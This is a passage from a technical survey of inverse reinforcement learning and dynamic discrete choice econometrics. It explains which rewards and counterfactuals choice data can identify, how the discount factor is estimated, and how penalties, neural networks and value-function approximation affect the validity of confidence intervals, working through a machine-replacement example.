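Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not limit the preferences the model can represent, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Any set of choice probabilities is compatible with any anchor, so the anchor never worsens the fit, and a wrong anchor cannot be detected from the fit. If the true reward of the anchor action varies across states in a way the analyst has not allowed for, the error distorts the estimates of the other rewards, as in the second row.

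A formula with few parameters can also select one reward. In the machine example, the formula sets the reward for keeping a new machine to zero and makes replacement cost the same in both states. The replacement costs stay equal only if c(new) equals c(worn), and the reward for keeping a new machine then stays at zero only if both are zero. With only two states, this formula fits any pair of replacement probabilities. Rust's bus model has far fewer cost parameters than mileage intervals, so its formula cannot fit most patterns of replacement, and the data can reject it.

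Another restriction, common in machine learning, makes the reward depend on the state but not on the action. Kang reports that this determines the reward up to a constant only if actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. The machine example meets this condition. However, such a reward would make the log odds of replacement equal for new and worn machines. They are −1.369 for new machines and −0.369 for worn ones, so the restriction does not fit the data.

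IRL methods that impose no explicit restriction on the reward must still select one of the rewards that fit the observed choices. Rawat and Rust describe the various algorithms as different principles for making this selection. For example, an early method by Ng and Russell selected the reward under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

### Which predictions survive the ambiguity

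An analyst may not need to know the reward exactly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the changes in the reward that each source of data leaves undetected with the changes that don't affect each task the reward is used for. Data are sufficient for a task if no change that they leave undetected affects the task.

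The only changes in the reward that choice data cannot detect are those produced by c, so the data still determine a counterfactual prediction if it is the same for every c. *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) examines which counterfactuals meet this condition. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper urges caution because predicted behaviour and welfare can depend on the restriction, but it also identifies important classes of counterfactuals that do not depend on it.

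The machine has examples of both. The table gives the predicted probability that the owner replaces a worn machine.

| Change | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| Subsidy of 0.5 for each replacement | 51% | 51% |
| Replacement costs rise by half | 22% | 30% |
| A new machine that is kept stays new half the time | 47% | 38% |
| The owner stops caring about the future (β = 0) | 27% | 48% |

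The subsidy adds a known amount to the reward and doesn't change the transitions or β. The two sets of rewards still differ by c(s) − βE[c(s′)], so they must predict the same choices. Raising costs by half is different because the size of the change depends on the estimated cost. It subtracts 1 from the original reward for replacing a worn machine but only 0.5 from the alternative one. A price rise in dollars can have the same problem. To convert it into reward units, Rust's method compares the price of an engine with the estimated replacement cost, which depends on the restrictions.

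When the transitions change so that new machines last longer, the two reward functions predict opposite changes in how often the owner replaces worn machines. Under the original rewards, a new machine is worth having and a longer-lasting one is worth more, so the owner replaces worn machines more often. Under the alternative rewards, a new machine makes the owner worse off, and a longer-lasting one does more so, which leads the owner to replace worn machines less often.

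The source of the error is an average taken under the old transitions. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that an analyst can attach c(s) − βc(s′) to each realised move from s to s′ without changing the best policy, whatever the transition probabilities are. A reward of the form r(s,a), however, already contains the average of c(s′) under the old probabilities. If E′ denotes the average under the new ones, the altered reward produces the same choices as the true reward plus an error of

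β { E′[c(s′) | s, a] − E[c(s′) | s, a] }

In the example, the expected c after keeping a new machine falls from 1 to 0.5. The alternative rewards therefore predict the choices the original owner would make if the reward for keeping a new machine were 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 lower. Such an error changes no choices if it is the same for every action in every state, because it then only adds a constant to the reward. If it is equal across actions but differs between states, it can still change choices, because it changes how attractive each state is to reach.

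Van der Laan and colleagues prove that choices also reveal two other things, as long as the transitions and β stay the same. The first is how people would behave if some options were removed, for example if physicians could no longer prescribe a certain treatment. The second is the difference in expected total reward between two policies with the same distribution of starting states. Changing the reward by c raises the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of c over the starting states, so the difference doesn't change. An analyst can therefore tell how much better one replacement rule is than another, but not whether the owner is better off with a new machine or a worn one.

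### Watching the same agent in more than one environment

Reward functions that fit an agent's choices equally well in one environment can predict different choices in another, so observing the agent in both may distinguish them. If the analyst could observe the machine owner after new machines became more durable, a replacement rate near 47% for worn machines would support the original rewards, while a rate near 38% would support the alternative.

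Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two agents have the same reward but face different transitions or have different discount factors, all of which the analyst knows. If the environments differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to an additive constant. Predicting behaviour doesn't require knowing the constant, because it doesn't affect choices in any environment.

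*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test of whether two environments differ enough, which an analyst can run before collecting any choices. The unknowns are the values of all the states in each environment, or 2|S| numbers. Requiring the two environments to imply the same reward gives one linear equation for each state and action. The reward is unique up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of these equations are linearly independent. For the machine before and after the change in durability, three are independent, which is the number required. Observing two owners who face the same transitions but have different known discount factors would also be enough.

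Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Suppose that in the second environment a new machine stays new only 1% of the time. A difference of 1 between c(worn) and c(new) then acts like an extra cost of only 0.009 for keeping a new machine. With 1,000 decisions about new machines, the estimated log odds of replacement have a standard error of about 0.08, much larger than 0.009, so the second environment would be almost useless.

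Choices cannot reveal some rewards, however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous state variable, which the agent's actions do not affect, such as the weather or the state of the market. If a firm's owner dislikes recessions and no action can prevent one, that dislike affects the value of all actions equally, so it never influences a choice.

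It also has no effect on predicted choices while recessions remain outside the owner's control. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that chooses its investment while its productivity varies exogenously. The model has 400 states, so the required rank is 799, but two environments with different productivity risk gave a rank of only 552. The rewards that fitted both environments still correctly predicted the firm's behaviour in a third. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

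All these results assume that the reward stays the same across environments. A researcher who compares two people, or one person before and after a reform, has to defend that assumption separately.

### The discount factor

So far the analyst has known β, but choices don't determine it either. A result of Magnac and Thesmar implies that for every β between 0 and 1, some reward explains the observed choices perfectly. In the machine example this is true even with the two-parameter formula. With β in place of 0.9, the previous section's formula for the replacement cost becomes

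replacement cost = 1.369 + 0.701β

The wear cost is 1 for any β, but the replacement cost an analyst reports depends on the β they assume. It is 1.72 for β = 0.5, 2.00 for β = 0.9 and 2.06 for β = 0.99.

Researchers usually fix the discount factor β at a plausible value such as 0.95 (Abbring and Daljord, 2019, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). Estimating β from choices requires variation that affects the future but not the current reward. For example, under an American drug insurance plan, patients paid 25% of their drug costs until their spending for the year reached $2,510, and then paid the full cost until it reached $5,726. A patient who looks ahead will start to cut back before reaching the first threshold, even though a prescription still costs the same, whereas one who ignores the future will cut back only after crossing it.

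Abbring and Daljord formalise this as an exclusion restriction, under which the reward is equal in two situations with different futures. If the reward of a reference action is also fixed, the restriction gives an equation in which the discount factor β is the only unknown. The equation can have more than one solution, although many applied researchers had assumed otherwise. In an example with three states and two actions, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 explain the same data. This is possible because β affects both how much a person cares about a difference in future value and how large that difference is. A person who cares little about a large difference can therefore behave like one who cares a great deal about a small one.

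Magnac and Thesmar had obtained a single solution by equating "current values" instead of rewards. Current values compare two sequences of actions and include some future rewards. Abbring and Daljord argue that this restriction is hard to justify in practice, and that researchers often cite the result to support the simpler restriction on rewards, for which it doesn't hold.

The simpler restriction gives a unique answer in some important cases, including renewal problems, in which an action such as replacement resets the state. Suppose we know from an outside source that replacing a new machine costs exactly 2 units more than keeping it. Then β = (2 − 1.369)/0.701 = 0.9. This estimate is very imprecise. With 1,000 decisions in each state, the replacement cost has a standard error of 0.139, so β has a standard error of 0.139/0.701, or about 0.2, and a 95 per cent interval would run from about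 0.5 to beyond 1.

Exclusion restrictions also make the model testable. Without restrictions on rewards, it can fit every possible set of choice probabilities. If an analyst assumed that neither the cost of keeping a machine nor the cost of replacing it depends on whether the machine is new or worn, the model would predict equal replacement rates for new and worn machines, and the data would contradict that prediction.

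### What the confidence interval covers

A confidence interval allows for sampling error but takes the restrictions as given. With 1,000 decisions in each state, assuming β = 0.5 instead of the true 0.9 moves the typical 95 per cent interval for the replacement cost from 1.73–2.27 to 1.50–1.94, which excludes the true cost of 2.

Predictions can have the same problem. Applying the delta method to the forecast for more durable machines gives an interval of about 44 to 51 per cent when the anchor is replacement, and 35 to 41 per cent when it is keeping. The intervals don't overlap, although both come from the same 2,000 decisions. Each is valid if its anchor is correct, but the choices cannot show which anchor is correct. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the owner's accounts or behaviour in another environment.

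An estimated reward is therefore best read as a conditional statement, such as "the cost of replacement, if it is the same in both states and β is 0.9". The standard error covers uncertainty about the cost under those assumptions, but not uncertainty about the assumptions themselves. The prediction about the subsidy depends on fewer assumptions, and its interval is about 48 to 54 per cent whichever action serves as the anchor. Changing β affects the prediction only slightly. An analyst who assumed β = 0 would predict a replacement rate of 53 per cent instead of 51.

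## What guarantees does inverse reinforcement learning have of its own?

Researchers in IRL have proved many theorems about their methods, but few of these concern confidence intervals. A typical theorem establishes one of the following:

- The algorithm converges. With enough computation it finds the reward that best fits the data at hand, which may still be far from the true reward.
- The estimate is accurate. With at least n demonstrations, the estimated policy or reward is within a stated distance of the true one with high probability.
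- The intervals are valid. They contain the true value at the stated rate.

An analyst could turn an accuracy bound into an interval, but the interval would usually be far too wide, because the bound has to hold in the worst case. The bound also often contains unknown constants. The main families of IRL methods compare as follows.

| Family | Which reward it selects | Convergence | Accuracy | Valid intervals |
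|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | One under which the expert clearly beats other policies | Some versions | Policy only | No |
| Maximum entropy, linear reward | One that reproduces the expert's average features | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reward is identified |
| Bayesian | A distribution over rewards, given a prior | Yes, for the sampler | In large samples, if the reward is identified | Same conditions |
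| Adversarial | One whose simulated choices resemble the real ones | Not in general | Special cases | Parametric models only |
| Neural maximum likelihood | One that makes the observed choices most probable | Under strong conditions | Under strong conditions | No |

### Matching an expert without knowing the reward

Ng and Russell introduced the first max-margin method, and Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng later developed one based on features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward depends only on the weights and on the expected discounted total of each feature. Rawat and Rust credit Abbeel and Ng with showing that matching the expert's feature totals is enough to imitate the expert, although it does not determine the weights.

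It is easy to work out how much data this takes. Suppose there are k features, each between 0 and 1, so that each discounted total is between 0 and 1/(1 − β). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, implies that all k averages over n independent trajectories are within η of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

n ≥ log(2k/δ) / (2η²(1 − β)²)

If a policy reproduces the observed averages to within η, its expected total reward is within 2η of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. With ten features, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, about 1,200 trajectories are enough for η = 0.5. This guarantee is useful for training a robot, because it covers performance under the true reward even if nobody knows that reward, but it offers very little to someone who wants to recover the reward itself.

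*The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (O'Briant, 2024) tested how well such methods recover rewards. The simulated agents moved around a grid of 25 cells, and the analyst had 10, 50 or 100 trajectories of ten steps each. O'Briant compared Rust's nested fixed point algorithm with Ng and Russell's linear programming method and Abbeel and Ng's projection method, and rescaled every estimate to run from −1 to 1. The agents either had normally distributed preference shocks or faced "wind", which replaced the best action with a random one 30 per cent of the time. In one grid, the cells beside the centre had a true reward of 0.95. The table shows the average estimate over 20 simulations with 100 trajectories each, with standard deviations in parentheses.

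| Method | Preference shocks | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | 0.94 (0.05) | −0.87 (0.14) |
| Projection | 0.93 (0.09) | 0.58 (0.65) |
| Linear programming | 0.95 (0.22) | 0.10 (0.31) |

With preference shocks, the projection method was nearly as accurate as the nested algorithm. It was much faster in small problems, taking 2 seconds instead of 55 with ten trajectories, but not in a grid with five reward parameters. The linear programming method looks accurate only when its estimates are averaged. It can return only −1, 0 or 1, so an average of 0.95 means that 19 simulations gave 1 and one gave 0. Estimates that take only a few values do not form a bell curve, so a standard error would not describe them.

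With wind, the nested algorithm had the wrong model of the noise, and its estimates clustered fairly tightly around a value with the wrong sign. The projection method simulated the wind correctly, but its estimates were widely scattered. O'Briant explains that an agent subject to wind always aims for the best action, so doubling every reward doesn't change the data, whereas it would if the agent were subject to preference shocks.

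### Maximum entropy as maximum likelihood

Maximum-entropy IRL also matches feature totals, but it assumes the softmax model, and this gives it a likelihood. As before, let the reward be z(s,a)·θ and let h(s,a) be the expected discounted total of the features z, now calculated under the model's own policy. Let h̄(s) be the average of h(s,a) over that policy's actions. Differentiating the soft Bellman equation gives h(s,a) as the slope of Q(s,a) with respect to θ, and h̄(s) as the slope of V(s). Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the score of one choice is

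h(s,a) − h̄(s)

Now take a long trajectory, multiply the score at time t by βᵗ, and add up. Because h(s,a) = z(s,a) + β E[h̄(s′) | s, a], most terms cancel:

Σ βᵗ [h(sₜ,aₜ) − h̄(sₜ)] = Σ βᵗ z(sₜ,aₜ) − h̄(s₀) − Σ βᵗ⁺¹ { h̄(sₜ₊₁) − E[h̄(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ] }

The first two terms on the right are the observed feature totals minus the totals the model predicts from the starting state. Maximum-entropy IRL chooses θ to make this gap zero on average. The last sum comes from randomness in the transitions. It has mean zero and disappears when transitions are deterministic. In a deterministic problem with a fixed horizon and no discounting, matching features is therefore exactly maximum likelihood estimation.

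Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, prove a general equivalence between maximum-entropy IRL and Rust's nested algorithm for linear rewards. They write the objective as an average over all the trajectories the expert might produce, so the luck averages out. In a finite sample with random transitions the two estimates can differ, but the classical argument still works. At the true θ, the gap between observed and predicted features has mean zero. If G is the gap for one trajectory and J is the rate at which its expected value falls as θ rises, the estimation error is approximately J⁻¹ times the average gap. The estimate is then asymptotically normal with variance

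J⁻¹ Var(G) J⁻¹ / n

An analyst can compute this from quantities that the algorithm already uses, or re-estimate θ on resampled trajectories. The conditions are those of the classical theorem, with known transitions. When rewards are linear and the model is solved exactly, IRL researchers therefore omit standard errors out of habit rather than for a theoretical reason.

Matching features does have a computational advantage. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, show that it amounts to maximising

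average of Σ βᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ; θ) over the observed trajectories − E[V(s₀; θ)]

For a linear reward this function is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. For any fixed policy, the expected reward plus entropy is linear in θ, and V is convex because it is the maximum of these linear functions. Zeng and colleagues note that the likelihood for one of Rust's bus groups is not concave.

They also argue that their objective is more accurate than the likelihood of the observed choices, because a finite dataset may represent the transitions poorly. But when the transitions are known, the likelihood gives the more accurate estimate of θ. Suppose half of all machines are worn, each owner makes a single decision, and 40.9 per cent of worn machines are replaced. A sample of 1,000 machines includes 520 worn ones, of which owners keep 307. Maximising the likelihood of the choices uses the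 520 and gives a replacement probability of 0.41. Matching the 307 to a model that expects 500 worn machines gives 0.386. The second estimate is still consistent, but the chance surplus of worn machines adds noise to it.

### Approximating the value of the future

Sanghvi and colleagues place four estimators in one class because all of them maximise the log-likelihood of the choices under a softmax policy and differ only in the future behaviour used to calculate Q. The nested algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL use the policy that θ itself implies. Hotz and Miller's method uses the observed choice frequencies, and Aguirregabiria and Mira's method updates those frequencies.

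The researchers compared the methods in three simulated environments. The first was a grid with obstacles, where a few features described every cell. With few trajectories, maximum-entropy IRL did well there and the approximations did badly. Those trajectories were enough to estimate average features, but not a choice probability for every cell. The second was a version of the "mountain car" control problem with 10,000 states. Each state had its own feature, and all the methods needed about 400 trajectories to do well. In the third, the reward was a neural network, and the methods again performed similarly. With plenty of data, all the methods gave similar results in all three environments.

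The approximations were much faster. On the largest grid, maximum-entropy IRL took 10,699 seconds to train, the iterated method took 341 and Hotz and Miller's took 104. Sanghvi and colleagues measured predictive fit, the performance of the resulting policies and the distance between rewards. These all measure accuracy, so the experiments do not test whether any method's intervals would be valid.

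### Rewards from pairwise comparisons

Language-model developers also infer rewards from choices, usually by asking people which of two responses they prefer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats text generation as a decision process whose reward function has to come from human data. In the usual comparison model, a person prefers response A to B with probability exp r(A) / {exp r(A) + exp r(B)}, which is the softmax rule with two options and no future rewards. This probability depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). If 640 out of 1,000 independent raters prefer A, the estimated difference is log(0.64/0.36) = 0.575, with a standard error of 0.066 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 0.70. If the reward is linear in known features, the model is ordinary logistic regression, and standard software computes the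 intervals. Repeated judgements by the same rater require a correction for dependence. These simple intervals are not available for a neural reward model, for the same reasons as in neural IRL, even though there is no value function to approximate.

### What a Bayesian posterior guarantees

Bayesian IRL multiplies a prior distribution over rewards by the likelihood of the observed choices to get a posterior distribution. The posterior provides credible intervals, which contain a chosen share of its probability, such as 95 per cent. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir, who introduced the method in 2007, drew samples from the posterior with a Markov chain. Convergence theorems for such chains guarantee that enough samples will describe the posterior accurately, but not that the posterior is near the truth.

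In large samples, credible intervals can often be used as confidence intervals. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with a standard deviation equal to the usual standard error. The theorem requires a correct likelihood, an identified parameter of fixed dimension and a prior that does not rule out the true value. In small samples, or with a very flexible reward, the prior can still strongly influence the posterior.

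If the reward is not identified, more data will not remove the prior's influence. The original and alternative rewards in the machine example give every dataset the same likelihood, so an analyst who initially considers the original rewards four times as plausible as the alternative ones will still do so after a million observations. The posterior shows this ambiguity, which a single estimate hides, but the probabilities it assigns to the two rewards come entirely from the prior.

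The likelihood can also be wrong. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir put the Q from the hard Bellman equation into the softmax rule. This treats variation in choices as mistakes the agent does not anticipate. If the shocks in the machine example are real, the hard version still fits the replacement rates exactly, but with a replacement cost of 2.269 instead of the true value of 2. With a flat prior and 10,000 decisions in each state, the 95 per cent credible interval would run from about 2.17 to 2.37, which excludes the true value.

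### What penalties, early stopping and neural networks break

Analysts often add a penalty to the likelihood to discourage extreme rewards. Suppose the machine analyst has 1,000 decisions in each state and subtracts 2.5(θ₁² + θ₂²) from the log-likelihood. When the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, the estimates are 0.85 and 1.78 instead of 1 and 2. The penalty also reduces the standard error of the replacement cost from 0.139 to about 0.12. The usual interval would therefore be narrower and centred too low, so it would contain the true cost in fewer than 60 per cent of samples.

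If the penalty stays fixed as the sample grows, this bias shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error. With a flexible reward, however, analysts usually tune the penalty to predict well, accepting some bias to reduce noise. The best penalty for prediction typically leaves bias and noise similar in size, so the bias never becomes negligible.

Stopping an optimiser early has much the same effect, because it leaves the estimate partway between its starting point and the best fit. The estimate approaches the best fit more slowly in some directions than in others, and in the machine data it is slow when both costs must rise together, because the likelihood then changes little. If we approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic and start from zero costs, 50 steps of gradient ascent with a standard step size leave the replacement cost about 0.18 too low, which is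 more than one standard error.

In a neural network, many different settings of the weights can also produce the same reward function, for instance when two hidden units swap places, and there may be more weights than observations. The information matrix then has no inverse, so the analyst cannot use the classical standard error formula. The analyst can still draw inferences about the reward function itself, or an average of it, but a flexible estimate of a function usually converges more slowly than 1/√n and is biased. Van der Laan and colleagues remove the first-order effect of that bias for some summaries of the reward.

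### Adversarial methods

Adversarial methods train a classifier to tell the expert's choices from simulated ones, and a policy to produce choices that the classifier cannot tell from the expert's. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used this approach for imitation. The trained classifier provides a kind of reward, but Rawat and Rust explain that this reward also reflects the transitions in the training environment. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained this way failed completely after researchers disabled two of its legs.

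Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the reward from the transitions by giving the classifier's score the form

g(s,a) + β h(s′) − h(s)

The h terms absorb the changes in reward that cannot be detected from choices, and g is meant to be the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant when transitions are deterministic and both the true reward and g depend only on the state. This is an identification result about the optimum with unlimited data, and it does not guarantee that training will reach that optimum or that an estimate from a finite sample will be close to it. Zeng and colleagues found that the method performed poorly on their robot tasks despite considerable tuning.

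Rewards in economics nearly always depend on actions, so the theorem rarely applies to them. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues solved this problem with an anchor. Readers could stop reading at any point, and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero.

Kaji and colleagues obtain a stronger statistical result for adversarial estimation of parametric models. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the result is that with a logistic classifier the method is equivalent, in large samples, to matching an optimally weighted set of simulated moments. If the model is correct, the estimator is as precise as maximum likelihood. Adversarial training is therefore compatible with valid intervals in principle. The result requires a finite-dimensional, identified θ and an optimiser that has solved the game between the two models, and a typical neural implementation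 of IRL meets neither condition.

### Neural maximum likelihood

Zeng and colleagues developed an algorithm for maximising the likelihood without solving the whole decision problem at every step. Each round improves the policy once under the current reward, draws one trajectory from the expert's data and one from the policy, and moves θ in the direction

Σ βᵗ ∇r(sₜ,aₜ; θ) along the expert's trajectory − the same sum along the policy's

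They prove that after K rounds the average squared slope of the objective is of order 1/√K, plus a term for errors in approximating Q. A small slope means that the algorithm has nearly stopped moving, possibly at a local maximum that is not the best fit. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the transitions or can simulate them, and its constants grow with the number of states and actions. For a linear reward, the objective is concave, so the algorithm converges to the best fit if the rewards of a reference action are known.

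Their accuracy bound for linear rewards concerns the policy. Let the rewards be between 0 and C. The bound states that the fitted model's expected discounted log-likelihood is within ε of the true model's, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of trajectories is at least

2C² log(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − β)²)

The shortfall in log-likelihood equals 1/(1 − β) times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the estimated one. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. With C = 1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an average divergence below 0.01 takes about 74,000 trajectories.

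The proof has a gap, however, because it applies a bound for a single θ chosen in advance to an estimate fitted to the same data. The feature-count bound above fills the gap, since it holds for all weights at once. With ten features between 0 and 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, the requirement becomes about 120,000 trajectories. Under classical large-sample theory, a correct model with ten parameters would need only about 900 independent decisions to reach the same accuracy with the same probability. The finite-sample bound holds for every sample size without a normal approximation, but it is far too loose to replace a standard error.

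In practice the algorithm imitates well. With five expert trajectories, it scored 3,290 on a simulated hopping robot, compared with 3,531 for the expert and 103 for copying the expert's actions. In a separate test, the researchers inferred a reward from one trajectory of a four-legged robot and used it to train a robot with disabled legs. The disabled robot scored 188, compared with 130 using Fu and colleagues' adversarial method and 320 when trained on the true reward. The inferred reward was useful in the new environment, although it was not equivalent to the true one.

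Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, go further and prove convergence to the true parameters for some neural networks, without a model of the transitions. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, fits a network for Q by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the choices, which determines the differences in Q between actions. The second is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation for an anchor action, which determines the level of Q.

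The Bellman error includes the expected value of the next state, but each observation has only one next state. Using the observed V(s′) in place of its expectation would add β² times the variance of V(s′) to the squared error, which would favour functions that are too flat. GLADIUS trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′), and subtracts an estimate of this variance. The estimated reward is Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a).

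Kang and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the objective is steep enough wherever it is above its minimum that gradient descent cannot get stuck. After T steps with n observations, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most C′/n plus a term that vanishes as T grows. The error is thus of order 1/√n, as in classical theory. However, the theorem does not provide a confidence interval, because it does not give the distribution of the error and the constant C′ depends on unknown features of the problem.

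Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. With 1,000 buses observed for 100 periods each, the average error in the reward was 0.52 per cent, compared with 0.71 per cent for the nested algorithm, which had the correct cost formula and the true transitions. This is surprising, since maximum likelihood should be very hard to beat when its assumptions hold. They point out that most observations were at low mileages, and that they weighted the errors accordingly. The comparison also appears uneven, because GLADIUS takes the anchor's reward as known while the nested algorithm estimates both costs. At the tenth mileage level, where the data contained no decisions to keep the engine, the true reward for keeping it was −10. GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and the nested algorithm −10.12, so the correct formula helped most where there was no data.

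GLADIUS can also handle problems that are far too large to solve exactly. When the researchers added 100 irrelevant state variables, its average error rose to only 11 per cent. But the convergence theorem has two demanding conditions. First, every small change in the network's weights must change Q by at least a certain amount. Kang and colleagues cite results that suitably large networks satisfy this condition with high probability, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that many different settings of the weights in such networks produce the same Q. Second, some setting of the weights must reproduce the true Q exactly. If the network can only approximate Q, part of the error may remain however many observations the analyst collects.

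## What does a fixed approximation error do to the estimates?

In a large state space, an analyst usually has to approximate the value function with a grid, a polynomial or a neural network. If the analyst never refines the approximation, collecting more observations barely changes its error, because the error comes from the calculation and not from sampling. The estimate of θ then converges to a wrong number, called the pseudo-true value, while its standard error keeps shrinking.

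*Comments on “Convergence Properties of the Likelihood of Computed Dynamic Models”* (Ackerberg, Geweke and Hahn, 2009) gives a simple example. The data follow y = γ + v, where v is normal noise with mean zero, but a numerical error turns the analyst's model into y = γ + δ + v. The maximum likelihood estimate of γ is the sample average of y under the correct model, but that average minus δ under the computed model. More data bring the average closer to γ but have no effect on δ, so the estimate from the computed model converges to γ − δ.

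### From the value function to the reward

In a choice model, the approximation error affects the estimate of θ through the log odds. Suppose there are two actions, a and a′, and let e(s) be the error in the difference between their expected future values, E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, a′]. The computed log odds of action a are then wrong by βe(s), and the maximum likelihood estimate of θ shifts to offset this error.

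To find out how far θ moves, let x(s) be the slope of the log odds with respect to θ, and f(s) the share of observations in state s. In a large sample, the likelihood is at its maximum when

Σ f(s) x(s) { true probability of a in s − predicted probability of a in s } = 0

If θ is off by a small amount b, the predicted probability is off by about π(a|s){1 − π(a|s)} times the error in the log odds, which is x(s)·b + βe(s). Substituting this and solving for b gives the bias:

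b ≈ −β [Σ w(s) x(s) x(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ Σ w(s) x(s) e(s), with w(s) = f(s) π(a|s){1 − π(a|s)}

This is −β times the coefficients from a weighted regression of e(s) on x(s). The bias is therefore proportional to the value error and also depends on the error's pattern across states. If the error varies across states in the same way as the effect of some reward parameter, it directly biases the estimate of that parameter. If it is uncorrelated with all the slopes, it has almost no effect on the estimate of θ, but the fitted choice probabilities will still be wrong.

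In the machine example, keeping always leads to a worn machine and replacing to a new one, so e(s) is the same in both states. It has the same effect as a change in the replacement cost and does not affect the estimated wear cost. If the analyst's approximation always overstates the value gap V(new) − V(worn) by 0.1, the estimated replacement cost converges to 2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.09.

| Decisions in each state | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Intervals containing the true cost of 2 |
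|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.139 | 1.82 to 2.36 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.044 | 2.00 to 2.18 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 2.06 to 2.12 | Almost none |

The coverage of a 95 per cent confidence interval depends only on the ratio of the bias to the standard error. A bias of half a standard error reduces coverage to 92 per cent, a bias of two standard errors to 48 per cent, and a bias of four to 2 per cent. The standard error shrinks as the dataset grows, but the bias from a fixed approximation error does not, so an approximation that is good enough for a small dataset can be inadequate for a large one.

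### A machine with a constant future

A more severe approximation replaces the continuation value with a constant. This can happen by accident, for instance if an analyst calculates values on a grid so coarse that new and worn machines fall into the same cell. The constant is the same whether the owner keeps or replaces the machine, so it cancels out of the log odds. The estimates are therefore the same as if β were set to zero, and the estimated replacement cost converges to 1.37 instead of 2.

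With 1,000 decisions in each state, the standard error is 0.079. The typical 95 per cent interval is 1.21 to 1.52, and the true cost is eight standard errors from its centre. With only 100 decisions in each state, the wider interval would contain the true cost in about 28 per cent of samples.

As with β = 0, the error cannot be detected from the fit. In a model with more states than parameters, a bad approximation may also worsen the fit, but a good fit would not mean that the approximation is harmless.

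### How large the value error can be

The analyst doesn't know the true value function and so cannot measure the error directly. But it is possible to check how nearly the approximation V̂ satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Let Γ(V̂) be the result of substituting V̂ into the right-hand side of the equation. The Bellman error is the largest difference between V̂ and Γ(V̂) in any state. Since V = Γ(V), and Γ shrinks the distance between any two functions by at least the factor β,

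max |V − V̂| ≤ max |Γ(V) − Γ(V̂)| + max |Γ(V̂) − V̂| ≤ β max |V − V̂| + Bellman error

Rearranging gives

max |V − V̂| ≤ Bellman error / (1 − β)

The factor 1/(1 − β) is 20 when β is 0.95, and 10,000 when β is 0.9999, the value used in the bus study. In that study, one unit of reward was worth about $810 for the newest buses. A Bellman error of 0.001 units, or 81 cents, could therefore produce an error of up to 10 units in the value function, which is almost as large as the estimated cost of replacing an engine.

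Rawat and Rust explain why the situation is usually better than the bound suggests. If we add a constant C to the true value function, the Bellman error is (1 − β)C, so the value error is exactly as large as the bound allows. But the constant doesn't affect any choice, because it changes the value of every action by the same amount. Estimating θ requires only the differences in value between actions.

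In the machine example, each round of repeated substitution leaves 90% of an error in the overall level of V. It multiplies a small error in the value gap by 0.9 × (0.203 − 0.409) = −0.186, so that error changes sign and shrinks by more than four-fifths. The gap converges quickly because the owner may replace either machine, so both soon have similar futures. If actions led to futures that never met again, as when someone chooses between two lifelong careers, errors in the differences could be amplified by the full 1/(1 − β).

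Rawat and Rust cite a method by Nguyen that uses this fact. It subtracts the Bellman error in one reference state from the error in every other state, then minimises the sum of squares. A uniform shift in V̂ no longer counts as an error, so the approximation only has to fit the differences in value between states. According to Rawat and Rust, this gives more accurate policies in DDC problems.

### How fast the error has to vanish

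Analysts can avoid a permanent bias by refining the approximation as the sample grows, but economists have disagreed about how quickly this must happen. In 2006, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Juan Rubio-Ramírez and Manuel Santos bounded the difference between the exact likelihood of a sample and the likelihood from a computed model. Their bound is proportional to nδ, where n is the sample size and δ is the approximation error. They concluded that second-order errors in the agent's computed policy have first-order effects on the likelihood. A reader could infer that δ has to shrink faster than 1/n for estimates to be reliable.

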